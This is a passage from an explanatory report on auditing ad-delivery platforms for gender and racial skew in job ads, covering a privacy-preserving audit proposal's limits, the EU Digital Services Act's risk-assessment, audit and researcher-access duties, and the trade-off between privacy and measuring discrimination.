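For two groups, 100 scores, a tolerance of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, the audit needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it. The increase is usually about fourfold and never more than 6.34-fold. A tolerance of 0.2 is loose, and lowering it to 0.05 would raise the requirement to about 30,000 people per group, all of them known to be qualified for the job.

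The test could also miss an extreme skew. If men's scores were spread evenly from 51 to 100 and women's from 1 to 50, every man would outscore every woman, but the share of each group at any single score would differ by only 2 percentage points, well within the tolerance. The paper's version for continuous scores would detect this skew because it compares the share of each group above a given score.

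By design, the auditor would not see the model's code, its inputs or anyone's individual score. The auditor could also ask only a limited number of questions, because each answer weakens the privacy guarantee. The audit does not cover rivals' bids, so the auditor would find nothing wrong in the second warehouse example, where a rival's bid caused the skew.

The proposal also assumes that the platform answers truthfully, using the same model that delivers real ads. Imana and colleagues think legal penalties would encourage this, and cite what Volkswagen paid for breaking emissions rules. But Volkswagen's cars detected official tests and behaved differently during them, and an auditor would fear the same from a platform. Auditors could check the platform's answers by running paired ads on the live system.

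### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives authorities and researchers a legal right to some of this information. Its strictest duties cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have applied to Facebook and Instagram since August 2023.

These platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including discrimination, at least once a year and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The Act requires them to consider their systems for selecting and presenting ads. This requirement is not limited to job ads, so it also covers the housing and college ads that the AI Act's list leaves out. But it does not specify how to measure skew, so a platform could discuss discrimination in general terms without reporting how many women saw its job ads.

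Platforms must pay an independent organization to audit their compliance with the Act every year. KPMG, an accounting firm, produced such a report on TikTok in 2024 (cited in *Beyond the Checkbox*, 2026). Platforms must publish their risk assessments and audits, but can remove confidential information.

The Act also requires a public, searchable repository of ads, which must keep each ad for a year after it last appears. Each entry must give the ad's content, on whose behalf it ran, the main targeting criteria and the total number of people reached. That total must be broken down only for groups that the advertiser specifically targeted, so if an employer's targeting is neutral, the repository need not show how many men and women saw its ad.

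Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. A platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Regulators have stronger powers and can require a platform to explain how it designed and tested its algorithms.

The best-known evidence about job ads in Europe comes from French and Dutch tests that Global Witness ran in early 2023, before these duties applied to Facebook. The later rulings against Meta relied on those tests. Some of the European Commission's early enforcement concerned access to information. In October 2025, it made a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for failings in X's ad repository and its treatment of researchers.

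### Privacy and the search for discrimination

Better measurement usually requires more data about people's race, sex or other protected traits, but there are good reasons not to collect them. Someone could steal the data or use them to exclude the people an audit is meant to protect. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on race for such reasons. Corpus and Koenecke add that guessing someone's gender from browsing denies them control over how others classify them, and that Google's labels leave out many people. Buying the data from brokers may be no better, since earlier studies they cite found some brokers' demographic labels less accurate than a coin flip.

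Auditors raise privacy concerns too. The American audits put voters' names and addresses to a use that those voters did not know about.

However, nobody can measure racial skew without some information about race, and a platform that does not record race can still deliver ads unevenly by race. When Facebook removed several personal traits from its lookalike tool in 2019, the resulting audiences barely changed. Platforms also have a commercial interest in arguing for privacy. Facebook has cited EU data protection law as a reason to limit what it shares with researchers.

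An auditor could reduce the conflict by recruiting volunteers who agree to share their details with the auditor, as the 2022 proposal suggests. The platform would not have to collect anyone's race, although it might guess what distinguishes two lists that the auditor uploads separately. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and the people most worried about misuse of their data are probably the least likely to take part.
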